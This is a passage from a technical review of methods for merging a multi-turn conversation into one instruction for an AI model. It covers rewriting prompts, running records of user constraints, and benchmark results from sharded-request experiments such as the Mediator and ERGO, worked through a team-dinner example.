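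The label applies to the whole rewrite, so training doesn't show the model which words made the plan better. If a rewrite lost a constraint but won because it captured a change of goal, training reinforces both. The model may also learn what suits this particular planner. The training data was also limited, because annotators had picked a winner in only 131 of the 315 comparisons between the three original rewriters.

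Mitra and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o on the human choices and another on a language model's choices. Human annotators again compared each version with Advanced, this time on 45 conversations held back from training. The version trained on human choices won 48.9% of the comparisons, tied 28.9% and lost 22.2%. The version trained on a model's choices won 28.9% and lost 37.8%, so it did somewhat worse than the prompt alone.

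The first result is 22 wins and 10 losses. If the two rewriters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. The figures for each type of conversation are even weaker evidence. The trained rewriter's best result, a 75% win rate on perfect-intent conversations, is six wins out of eight.

The advantage disappeared when Mitra and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full dataset with a language model as the judge. The rewriter trained on human choices won 26.8% of comparisons and lost 28.7%. It lost more often than it won on perfect-intent conversations (38.7% against 26.0%), but still won more often than it lost on shifted-intent ones. Because both the sample and the judge changed, this result doesn't settle whether the original gain was luck or the automatic judge missed a real improvement. The evidence for using a careful prompt instead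 of a plain summary is stronger than the evidence for training the rewriter.

### Whose messages the rewriter reads

Anyone designing a rewriter must first decide whether to give it the assistant's messages. Mitra and colleagues include them, as do Liu and colleagues in the prompt for their mediator. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, merge only what the user wrote, although they warn that rewriting can lose critical details.

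In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) also use only the user's messages to describe what the user wanted in each of 199,249 real conversations. They needed these descriptions to train models that imitate users, and they left out the assistant's replies so that they wouldn't distort the descriptions. Their first prompt asks for a deliberately general description, which doesn't require most of what the assistant wrote, but a merged instruction for a booking agent has to be more exact.

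Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for and against keeping the assistant's earlier messages, although they studied a model's next reply, not a merged instruction. When they replaced those messages with a placeholder, the replies were modestly worse but stayed on topic about as well. When they kept the messages, a language model acting as annotator found that 104 of 729 replies from GPT-5.2 (14.3%) carried over something unsuitable from an earlier answer. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept its previous content or approach despite the user's new instructions.

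To test whether the amount of text caused the problems, they took the replies with the three most common kinds of problem and replaced the assistant's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in every case. A rewriter could plausibly be affected in a similar way and copy the assistant's old guesses into the merged instruction.

In the dinner conversation, a rewriter that saw only the user's messages could not add the private room or the Italian food. But without the assistant's list, it could only turn the complaint about distance into a request for somewhere "not too far away". The programming example would also be harder, because without the assistant's question, "I want to build mobile and web apps" looks much more like a new request.

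Huang and colleagues also tried replacing each of the assistant's messages with a one-sentence summary, which often led to better replies than the full text. This might not work for the dinner example, because whoever writes the summary can't know which detail the user will refer to next. A natural summary of the list would be "The assistant suggested three Italian restaurants", which leaves out the 40 minutes.

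For a conversation as short as this one, including everything is better, with an instruction to use the assistant's messages only to interpret the user's. The rewriter can then take the 40 minutes from the list, because the user reacted to it, and ignore the private room. The instruction needs careful wording. One of the rules a model wrote for Liu and colleagues' mediator is to collect all numerical values "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the assistant's responses. A rewriter that applied this rule literally to the dinner would discard the 40 minutes and collect both 12 and 15.

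### What the prompt asks for

The rewriting prompt also determines how much of the conversation to keep. Mitra and colleagues ask for a single concise sentence giving "the latest user intent with only the necessary specifications". OpenAI stresses in its sample prompt for Deep Research that the instructions must include every detail from the user.

A rewriter following the first prompt might produce this:

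> Plan a team dinner in March for 15 people, under 50 dollars each, with vegan options.

The sentence states the goal correctly but omits the limit on distance and the ban on booking, though a model could reasonably treat the ban as something other than a "specification" of the dinner. Brevity can also remove facts that affect the plan. In another RECAP conversation, a user who wants to make sushi says they already have rice and seaweed. The rewrite that Mitra and colleagues present as good is only a request for help learning to make sushi with colourful vegetarian fillings, so a plan based on it could include buying rice.

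The second prompt is less likely to lose the ban, but it doesn't cover details that the user has replaced. A rewriter that took it literally could ask for a table for "about 12 people, or 15". The risk is lower in Deep Research, where the rewriter reads an initial request and the answers to a few questions, than in a long conversation with many corrections. For the dinner, the prompt should ask for every constraint that still applies and explicitly mention conditions on the assistant's own behaviour.

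The next choice is how to treat gaps. The dinner has no date, and a rewriter that is allowed to make necessary assumptions, as Advanced is, could easily treat a date as necessary and add "on a Friday evening in March". The benchmark might not discourage this, because its annotators were supposed to favour specific plans as well as penalise fabricated steps, and a plan for a particular evening looks more specific.

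OpenAI's stricter prompt rules this out, but it has the rewriter present the missing detail as flexible. That is reasonable for research, where an open question only makes the search broader, but a booking agent could read "any date in March" as permission to choose one. A user who hasn't mentioned a date may still have a preference, so an instruction for an agent that can act should say that the user hasn't chosen a date yet.

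OpenAI's prompt also adds things the user never asked for. It tells the rewriter to request tables where they would help, to specify the report's format and, for product and travel research, to prefer official websites. These are invented constraints by the definition used here, though mostly harmless ones. Another rule adds something the user does want, a request for a response in the user's language when that isn't English. The instruction must include this request because the next model won't see the original messages.

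OpenAI and Liu et al. both want the merged instruction in the first person, as if the user had written it. This makes it easy to paste into a new conversation, and it suits conditions such as "until I've seen the list". But it also makes the rewriter's guesses, such as "I'd like a private room", even harder to spot. The rewriter could instead use the third person and write "The assistant offered a private room, and the user did not respond", but that brings back some of the clutter that merging is meant to remove.

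A first-person instruction for the dinner that avoids these problems could read:

> Help me plan a team dinner in March for 15 people, two of them vegan, for under 50 dollars each. The restaurant has to be less than 40 minutes away. Don't book anything until I've approved a new list. I haven't told you the date or the city yet, so ask me if you need them.

The last sentence goes slightly beyond what the user said by adding an instruction for the next model about what to do with the gaps, but it doesn't fill them.

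## Keeping a running record of the request

A rewriter can update a list of what the user wants after every message, then write the merged instruction from that list when another model needs it. The turn-by-turn table for the dinner conversation is such a record. If the ban on booking is missing from the final instruction, the record shows whether the rewriter dropped it while updating the list, and at which message, or while writing the instruction.

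### Slots and values

The older form of this method is dialogue state tracking, which researchers developed for systems that book restaurants, hotels and taxis. *DiSTRICT* (2022) defines the dialogue state as a set of slot-value pairs. A slot is a kind of detail, such as a hotel's name, and its value is what the conversation says about it, such as "Courtyard Marriott". Developers define the slots in advance in a schema. Some slots accept only values from a fixed list, while others take text from the dialogue.

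The state accumulates over the conversation. *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) writes this as an update rule, given here with S for the state:

S_t = update(S_{t−1}, Ŝ_t)

At turn t, the model predicts Ŝ_t, the changes to the state. In an example from *Oh My Mistake!* (2021), the state contains European food, a taxi to Cambridge and the Lensfield Hotel. The user then writes, "Wait, it might be better to change taxi destination to stansted airport." The correct update replaces the taxi's destination and keeps the food and the hotel.

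Much of the dinner request would fit such a schema, with slots for the month, headcount and price limit. A diet slot could hold "vegan", but not the fact that only two of the 15 guests need it. "Don't book anything until I've seen the list" fits worst, because it describes what the assistant may do, not the restaurant. A developer could add a slot for permission to book, but would have to foresee every other condition users might set on the assistant's behaviour.

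Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to dialogue state tracking in *OnGoal*, a paper on a chat interface that tracks users' goals. They argue that dialogue state tracking relies on a predefined set of goals, whereas the tasks people bring to a language model keep changing. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older datasets also contain little revision and mostly show cooperative users adding to one goal within a single dialogue.

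Free text solves the problem of missing slots. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, a model reads each turn and writes entries in its own words. Each entry also has a priority (hard or soft), the turn and speaker it came from, and links to any entries it depends on. When the user changes something, the system marks the old entry as superseded and flags the entries that depended on it. It hides the old entry from the model that answers but keeps it for auditing. In the version of the dinner example with a 600-dollar total, the system would flag the amount per person for recalculation when the headcount changed.

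This system's structure helped, but most of its answers on a deliberately difficult benchmark were still wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system gave the current answer to 36.3% of the questions, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative using the same model.

### How OnGoal updates its list

OnGoal also keeps its goals as free text. It uses GPT-4o for three steps, separately from the model that the user is talking to:

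1. **Extract.** GPT-4o reads the user's latest message and copies out every clause that is a question, request, offer or suggestion. It adds a one-sentence summary of how to address each one.
2. **Merge.** GPT-4o receives the old goals and the new ones as two numbered lists. It replaces an old goal if a new one contradicts it, combines goals that are similar, and keeps those that are unique.
3. **Evaluate.** After the chat model replies, GPT-4o decides whether the reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, and quotes phrases from the reply as evidence.

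The interface shows the results as coloured symbols under each message. A side panel lists the current goals and has a timeline of what the merging step did to them. Users can lock a goal so that merging can't change it, mark it as complete, or restore one that merging removed.

The dinner conversation shows where these steps could go wrong. "Don't book anything until I've seen the list" is clearly a request, so the first step should extract it. "Two are vegan" is a statement, so a model that followed the prompt strictly could skip it. The first step also doesn't receive the assistant's list, which it would need to interpret "The second one is too far". In the second step, "Actually make it 15" should replace the old headcount, but a model that treated the two numbers as similar could combine them into "12 to 15 people".

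None of OnGoal's three operations deletes a goal, so it has the same gap as the model by Tack and colleagues. If the user dropped the price limit, GPT-4o could only replace it with something like "Price doesn't matter", unless the user removed the limit by hand. Yang uses seven operations, including revoking a constraint and letting one expire. A record needs operations like these for cases such as one in the benchmark *TurnFlow* (2026), where the plans for an anniversary dinner start with several restrictions for the guests and two of the restrictions later stop applying.

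Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people, ten using the full interface and ten using a plain chat with a basic list of goals. Each participant had 15 minutes to write an article with a language model for two imaginary bosses. The bosses had six goals between them, some of which conflicted, such as one wanting informal language and the other formal.

OnGoal's users rated the effort of reviewing their goals at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 in the group without it, and reported lower mental demand. They spent less time reading the chat (56.8 seconds on average against 66.5) but more time evaluating and reviewing goals. Average time on the three activities totaled about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it. Replies didn't meet more of the six goals with OnGoal, averaging 3.7 against 3.8 without it by the system's own evaluation.

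The study provides little evidence about whether the merging works. The researchers loaded the six goals in advance and locked them, so the second step could change only other goals that came up along the way. Participants rated the accuracy of that step at 4 out of 5 and the accuracy of the evaluation step at 2.9, but nobody compared the system's lists with lists made by experts.

### Corrections and standing rules

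Without a record, a model has to work out from the transcript which requests still apply. *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025) tested this on 8,001 dialogues about travel and leisure. In one, the user asks for a college to visit, then says "In fact" and asks for a park. Several messages later, the user asks what type of attraction they are interested in. The correct answer is "park", not "college and park".

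The wording of the correction made a large difference. GPT-3.5's majority answer over five runs was correct in 50.5% of dialogues when the user gave only the new value, as in "In fact, park", and in 76.9% when the user also named the old value, as in "Should have been park, not college". Part of the gain may come from a reply the researchers added in the second condition, in which the assistant confirmed the correction. These models date from early 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Still, "Actually make it 15" is the harder kind of correction because it doesn't mention the 12.

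Old values can keep influencing a model after a correction. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied cases in which a model searched a database using a value that the user had replaced. Stopping the model from attending to where the user first gave that value repaired 17 of 28 errors in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 in a Llama model. A record that passes on only current values similarly prevents the next model from attending to old ones, as long as that model doesn't also receive the transcript.

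*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested models on three tasks. In the first, the model had to follow a rule from the first message to answer in at most five sentences. In the second, it had to choose which of six tools each request needed as the user switched between topics, such as share prices and the weather. In the third, it had to keep track of the date, time and party size of a restaurant reservation, which the user might change. Each task had a single-message version and a version with a longer conversation. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o and the range across all nine models.

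| Task | GPT-4o, single message | GPT-4o, conversation | All models, single message | All models, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence limit | 96% | 63% | 27–96% | 11–89% |
| Choice of tool | 100% | 99% | 99–100% | 37–99% |
| Reservation details | 100% | 86% | 92–100% | 79–89% |

Changes of mind were not much harder than other distractions. The models got all three reservation details right in 85% of conversations where the user changed something, and in 86% of those that merely included small talk.

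A traditional schema records the reservation details, which the models could already recover fairly well from the transcript. They had far more trouble with the five-sentence limit, which is closer to a side constraint and would probably have no slot in the schema. But the two tasks measure different abilities. For the reservation, a model only had to report the details, while the sentence limit required it to obey a rule when the last question invited a long answer, so a model could have kept track of the limit and still broken it.

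### Linking each message to earlier ones

*GraphIF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records the relations between messages instead of a list of constraints. Its graph has a node for each turn and labelled links from the current turn to earlier ones. A link can mean, for example, that an earlier turn set a rule for the whole conversation, or that the current message modifies something in an earlier turn. A model identifies one relation, finds the turns it applies to, records both, and repeats until it finds no more. The system then describes these relations in a prompt and has the model revise its first draft of the reply.

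On conversations of more than 20 turns, this raised the share of replies that met every constraint from 51.3% to 77.0% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The improvement was smaller for a version twice that size, from 75.7% to 82.2%. Compliance improved most for rules that applied to the whole conversation.

Some of the gain could come from having a second try at the reply. When Li and colleagues kept the revision step and the relevant earlier turns but left out the explanation of how they were related, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 63.5%. The explanation therefore seems to matter too. When the model had to find all the relations in one pass, the result fell to 21.7%, much worse than with no graph. A Llama model in the same test still did better with a one-pass graph than without one, but both models did best when they built the graph step by step.

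### Writing a record and following it

A model told to keep a record of the request may be unable to keep an accurate one. Varshney and Yadav told Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current constraints before each answer. Its list was completely correct only 0.3% of the time. The share of conversations in which it obeyed every current constraint and no withdrawn one fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

After training, the model listed the constraints correctly on 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn constraints more than twice as often as before. The researchers brought that rate below its original level only after a further round of training on pairs of replies, one that followed a withdrawn constraint and one that didn't.

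They also gave the untrained model a perfect list. When the list included withdrawn constraints under the heading "do not follow", the model followed 38.0% of them. When the list had only the current constraints, the model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn ones, close to the 13.0% it followed without any list. These results support leaving withdrawn constraints out of the merged instruction.

Yang got better results by rewarding the record and the answer together during training. The test conversations ran for 30 turns, with users adding and replacing constraints. Over those turns, the share of replies that met every constraint fell by 16 to 33 percentage points for three Qwen models without this training, and by about three points for the trained versions. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much help today's strongest models need.

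Even a record that improves the overall result can introduce new errors. Dokme and Heck had five models write out all the slots and values again before each database search. The share of simulated users who got what they wanted rose from 27.2% to 32.8%, but only about half of the searches that would have been correct anyway stayed correct. Another method started from the model's own search and edited only the parts that seemed wrong. With that method, 96.5% of the correct searches stayed correct, and 37.1% of the simulated users got what they wanted. An update to a record should change only what the latest message affects.

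### How one bad update persists

Updating can carry mistakes forward, because each new record starts from the previous one. In *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019), the tracker got the whole record right on 81.0% of turns (joint goal accuracy) when it was given the correct previous record, but on 53.0% when it built on its own earlier predictions. Most of the errors came from deciding what to do with a slot, such as whether to change it, and far fewer from writing the new value.

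Modern models probably make fewer mistakes per update, but small risks add up. If each update had an independent 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrected, the record would have about an 18% chance of being wrong after ten updates. Losses can build up in a similar way when a conversation is summarized repeatedly.

*MoNET* (2022) describes a related problem, "state momentum", in which a wrong value persists because the tracker keeps repeating its previous prediction. Earlier trackers avoided relying on previous predictions by predicting the whole state from scratch at every turn, but they struggled to find the relevant details in a long history. The choice between a running record and a single rewrite therefore predates the language models now used for this task.

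An error analysis in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) separates new mistakes from inherited ones. In either group, the tracker may have missed a detail, made one up or wrongly overwritten a correct value. The distinction helps a developer locate the fault, since an inherited error comes from an earlier update. One remedy is to check every update before saving it. The tracker in *Amendable Generation for Dialogue State Tracking* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) drafts the state and then corrects it in a second pass.

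### The dinner conversation both ways

At the end of the dinner conversation, a free-text record could look like this:

| Entry | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Team dinner in March | User's first message | In force |
| Italian food | Assistant's suggestion | Not accepted as a requirement |
| About 12 people | User's second message | Replaced by 15 |
| Under 50 dollars each | User's second message | In force |
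| Private room | Assistant's offer | Not accepted |
| Two vegans | User's third message | In force |
| No booking before the user approves a list | User's third message | In force |
| 15 people | User's fourth message | In force |
| Nearer than 40 minutes | User's fourth message, with the assistant's list | In force |

The final step uses only the entries in force. Someone checking the result can see from the record that the private room was the assistant's idea and that the 40 minutes came from the user's reaction to a particular restaurant. A single rewrite, if it goes well, contains the same constraints but doesn't show where they came from.

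Suppose the system updates the record when the assistant lists the three restaurants, and treats the ban on booking as expired because the user has seen a list. The next update receives this record and the message "Actually make it 15. The second one is too far". Nothing in either would restore the ban, so the final instruction would leave it out. A model doing a single rewrite could make the same mistake, but its input would include the user's original words and the later rejection of one restaurant. If the user sent another message, the model would receive those words again for the next rewrite.

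With a fixed restaurant schema, the ban on booking might never enter the record. Every update could be correct under the schema, and the final instruction would still allow an agent to book a table.

The record also takes more steps here, since four user messages require at least four updates and a final step to write the instruction, while a single rewrite takes one model call. For a conversation this short, the single rewrite is better because the whole transcript is easy to read and an early mistake can't carry over. A record is more useful when a conversation runs to dozens of messages, or when the user can see the entries as they change and object to a wrong one before anything depends on it.

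## Whether a merged instruction improves the result

In the RECAP study, people preferred plans made from a careful rewrite, but a plan can look better without leading to a better result. To measure results, researchers need tasks whose answers software can check. Several groups have spread the requests for such tasks over a conversation and compared the results with those from the same model when it gets the complete request at once.

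### A request in five pieces

Laban and Hayashi took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each one into pieces that together contain the same information. The result is a sharded request. The problem about Jay's snowballs becomes five pieces:

1. How long will it be until Jay is ready?
2. The occasion is a snowball fight with his sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
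4. The goal is 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, two of them melt.

The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing and rewording it to suit the conversation. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user will probably give the rate of 20 an hour next.

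The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. Whenever it attempts an answer, the software scores the attempt, and the conversation ends once an answer is correct or the user has nothing left to reveal. Only the best attempt counts, and a model can make five attempts in a five-message conversation but only one when it gets the complete request at once.

The experiment has five conditions:

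| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concat | All the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list |
| Sharded | One piece per message |
| Recap | A Sharded conversation, then a last message that restates every piece |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated each time |

Recap and Snowball are both forms of restatement, which means they repeat the collected request inside the same conversation. Recap is unrelated to the RECAP benchmark, and Snowball is unrelated to Jay.

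### What a perfect merge could recover

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models in Full, Concat and Sharded on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, doing arithmetic, captioning tables and summarizing documents. The newest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025. On average, scores were 39% lower in Sharded than in Full. Scores in Concat were 95.1% of those in Full.

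Much of the drop comes from inconsistency. The researchers repeated each conversation ten times and compared good runs (90th percentile) with bad ones (10th percentile). Good runs scored 16% lower in Sharded than in Full, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next, even with the same information.

A perfect merge, one that kept every piece and added nothing, would be equivalent to Concat's bulleted list. If a model received it in a fresh conversation, without any earlier replies, the merge would undo almost nine tenths of the drop, since Concat scores are close to Full scores.

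The 95.1% partly reflects how the researchers chose the instructions. They kept an instruction only if models scored at least 80% as well on the list of pieces as on the original wording. This is a sensible check that splitting the instruction lost no information, but it also removes the cases in which Concat would have done badly.

The pieces are also unusually easy to merge. They never contradict each other or refer to something the assistant said, so copying them all is enough. In the dinner conversation, copying everything would list both 12 and 15 as the number of people.

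Laban and Hayashi cite the Concat results to support their advice to consolidate a failing conversation and start again. But software, not a model, put the pieces together to make the Concat lists. The results therefore support starting again with a correct merge, but don't show how often a model would write one.

Merging can't help much on a task that splitting doesn't harm. Laban and Hayashi also tried translation, with the user supplying two sentences at a time. GPT-4o scored 40.9 in Sharded and 35.9 in Full. Splitting did no harm here, presumably because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

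For tasks of that kind, splitting the instruction across two messages can be enough to make results less consistent. The researchers split 31 fairly complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's good and bad runs were 19 points apart when it received the complete instruction and 49 points apart when it received the instruction in two pieces.

### Restating the request in the same conversation

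Laban and Hayashi tested the two kinds of restatement on four of the tasks, leaving out captions and summaries.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message in Recap contains the same list as Concat, yet Recap recovered only about half of the gap between Sharded and Concat. The main difference is that Recap keeps the old conversation, including the model's failed answers, in the context window.

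The true effect of the old conversation is probably larger, because Recap has two advantages. Recap's last message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gives it another attempt, which can't lower the score when only the best attempt counts.

Only conversations that have already failed reach the restatement, so its effect can be measured on those alone. GPT-4o-mini failed 49.6% of its Sharded conversations, and about a third of those succeeded after the restatement. In Concat, which uses a fresh conversation, it failed only 15.6% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on problems it also failed in Sharded, a fresh conversation would have solved more than two thirds of the problems it failed there. For GPT-4o, 43% of the failed conversations succeeded after the restatement, and a fresh conversation would have solved at least 78%.

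Snowball did worse than Recap, although it gives the model the whole request so far in every message. Laban and Hayashi consider Snowball more realistic, because in real use there is no way to tell which message will be the user's last.

One likely reason restatement falls short is that models build on their old answers. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Correct programs were also 27% longer in Sharded than in Full, which suggests that models were patching earlier drafts instead of starting over. Warning GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once raised its score by only about one point.

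### Results for later models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop was still 33%, down from 39%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower in Sharded than in Full, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower. The other three models were older or smaller and lost between 19.3 and 22.4 points.

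These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in the new test, but its scores in Laban and Hayashi's table imply a loss of about 28 points. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and removed most of the randomness in the models' replies, among other changes. In their test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen and speak, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% in Full, 81.6% in Concat and 76.6% in Sharded. Splitting the request (Sharded) seems to have helped compared with the original wording (Full), but it hurt compared with a list of the same pieces (Concat). The other three commercial systems in the test also scored lower in Sharded than in Concat. Concat is the better baseline for judging a merge because it keeps the wording of the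 pieces and changes only how they arrive.

### The Mediator

Liu and colleagues tested a model-written merge in February 2026, using the same four tasks as the restatement experiment. Their rewriter, the Mediator, writes the merged request, and a separate assistant answers it. The table gives average scores, including those for two alternatives that the researchers tried only with GPT-4o-mini. One is a plain summary, and the other is Mem0, software that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves those that seem relevant.

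| What the assistant works from | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 86.9 | 91.1* | 94.7 |
| Sharded conversation | 53.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| Plain summary | 54.7 | – | – |
| Mem0 | 56.5 | – | – |
| Mediator's request | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

*The average of the four task scores. The paper prints 92.7.

For each model, the Mediator recovered about 60% of the performance lost by splitting the request. The summary recovered almost nothing on average. It raised the Python score from 51.4 to 57.1 but lowered the database query score from 52.5 to 44.9.

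This is good evidence that a rewriter can improve results, but it doesn't fairly compare reconstructing a request with summarising it, because the Mediator had help that the other two methods lacked. For each task, the researchers took five problems that a model had failed in a Sharded conversation but solved in a single message. A model compared each failed conversation with the complete request and wrote general rules for turning the conversation into the request. The researchers then added these rules to the Mediator's prompt.

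The rules came from examples of the output the benchmark rewards. One rule is to begin with the initial conditions and end with the core question, as arithmetic word problems usually do. The researchers removed the example problems from the test, but the Mediator could still learn from them how the remaining problems were likely to be worded. In practice, Liu and colleagues expect to get such example pairs from users who keep rephrasing a failed request until it works.

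They also put the pieces in a logical order, with the definition of the problem before its details, because they worried that a jumbled order would confuse models for reasons unrelated to the conversation. The order seems to have had little effect on the baseline, since GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 in these Sharded conversations and 50.4 in the original ones. But real users don't always explain things in a logical order, so rewriting may be harder outside the benchmark.

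### Was the information missing?

Liu and colleagues explain the drop differently from Laban and Hayashi. In their view, the missing information is "simply absent" from the conversation and has to come from a record of the user's past habits. Let H(I | C) be the uncertainty about the user's intent I that remains after reading the conversation C. With U for the record:

H(I | C, U) ≪ H(I | C)

If this were right, a larger or better-trained model wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would a rewriter that knew only the current conversation.

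Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't support the argument, because the model has the information it needs. The simulated user has revealed every piece by the last message, unless the model has already solved the problem. In Concat, a model gets those same pieces and no knowledge of the user, and it scores nearly as high as in Full. When discussing Mem0, Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model "usually has access to the raw information" but fails to work out how to apply it.

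The benchmark also has no individual users whose habits a rewriter could learn. One model plays every user, and the rules the paper prints are general advice, such as removing filler words and clarifying ambiguous terms. The Mediator may have succeeded by collecting scattered information into one message, which doesn't require knowing a user's habits.

Training also appears to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using each model's own behaviour on single-message requests as the guide to correct answers. It concludes that this largely closes the gap, which would be impossible if the conversation lacked the necessary information.

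The argument is stronger in the middle of a conversation. No rewriter can include the point that snowballs melt until the user mentions it. The argument also applies to real requests that never become complete, like the dinner without a date. A record of earlier dinners might show that the team always goes out on Thursdays, but assuming the same for this dinner would be a guess.

### ERGO

The Mediator rewrites the request whether or not the assistant is having trouble. ERGO, which Khalid and colleagues published in October 2025, does so only when the model becomes noticeably less certain. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability P(v) to every token v it could write next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain it is:

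H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. ERGO averages it over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If it has risen by more than a set threshold, ERGO does the following:

1. It gives the model all the user's messages so far and asks for a single, clear prompt.
2. It sends this prompt to a new instance of the model that can't see the old conversation.
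3. It continues the conversation from the new prompt and the new reply.

The assistant's earlier messages don't survive the restart, which suits sharded requests because their pieces make sense without them.

Khalid and colleagues report that average scores across five models were 56.6% higher than in Sharded. They also compare ERGO with the two kinds of restatement on five tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
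|---|---|---|
| Concat (called "Full" in their paper) | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Sharded | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Snowball | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Recap | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

On these figures, ERGO recovers most of what a perfect merge could, but restarts happened too rarely to explain the improvement. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 pieces, and a question had about six pieces, so at most 12 in every 100 questions involved a restart. Even if each restart had turned a complete failure into a complete success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a maximum gain of about 21 points, and the reported gain is 27.5.

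The rest probably comes from differences between the experiments. Khalid and colleagues ran only ERGO and copied the scores for the other conditions from Laban and Hayashi's paper. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 52.0 on Python tasks with ERGO but only 27.4 when Laban and Hayashi gave it the complete request, which also suggests that the two setups differ. ERGO allows several attempts, which could account for part of the gap.

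A smaller test with the same Llama model is more informative because it compares ways of timing the restarts. On tool-calling tasks, restarting when entropy rose improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for restarting after every five pieces and 4.5 for restarting at random. It also used the fewest restarts. On database queries, the entropy trigger gained more than the fixed schedule (40.0 points against 26.1) but used more than twice as many restarts.

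When the researchers set the restart threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy triggered a restart, Llama did no better than with the normal threshold and sometimes did worse. Merging can lose details, so it may be better not to merge a conversation that is going well.

### When the request changes

In all of these experiments, the user only adds information. In a July 2026 study, Tack and colleagues also had users revise details and switch tasks. Each conversation ends with the original benchmark request in force, so they could compare the model's final answer with its answer to the complete request.

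The tests covered nine models, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a conversation contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 80% to 71% on SQL database queries, and from 86% to 80% on repairing real software.

After each message, the researchers also asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted, then had another model check its reply. The table compares how often GPT 5.1 got this right in arithmetic conversations with how often models solved the task at the end. This test didn't cover conversations that combine all three kinds of change.

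| Changes in the conversation | GPT 5.1 states the request correctly | GPT 5.1, arithmetic | GPT 5.5, arithmetic | GPT 5.5, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.0% | 80% |
| Two reveals | 98.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 76% |
| Two revisions | 96.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 77% |
| Two switches | 82.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Two of each | – | 82.0% | 80.5% | 71% |

After a single change, GPT 5.1 stated the request correctly 99% of the time when the user added a detail (a reveal), 98% when the user corrected one (a revision) and 89% when the user changed the task itself (a switch).

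Accuracy follows much the same pattern. After two switches, GPT 5.1 got the request wrong 18% of the time, and its arithmetic accuracy was 11 points lower than when it was given the complete request. Misreading was common enough that it could explain the whole drop, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the researchers scored the request after every message and the arithmetic only at the end.

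Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 the correct current request with every message, while keeping the old conversation in its context window. This restatement was perfect because it came from the researchers' own record of what the user wanted. In SQL conversations with two switches, it raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. Accuracy stayed below the single-message score of 80% for every combination of changes. Reminding the model to reread the conversation helped less than the restatement.

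GPT 5.5 regained ten of the 15 lost points once it no longer had to work out the request for itself. It regained the other five only without the old conversation. The SQL test had 100 questions, so five points are five questions, and some of them could be due to chance. The table shows roughly how noisy the scores are, since GPT 5.5 did better with all six changes than with the two switches alone.

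### Misreading the request or being misled by old replies

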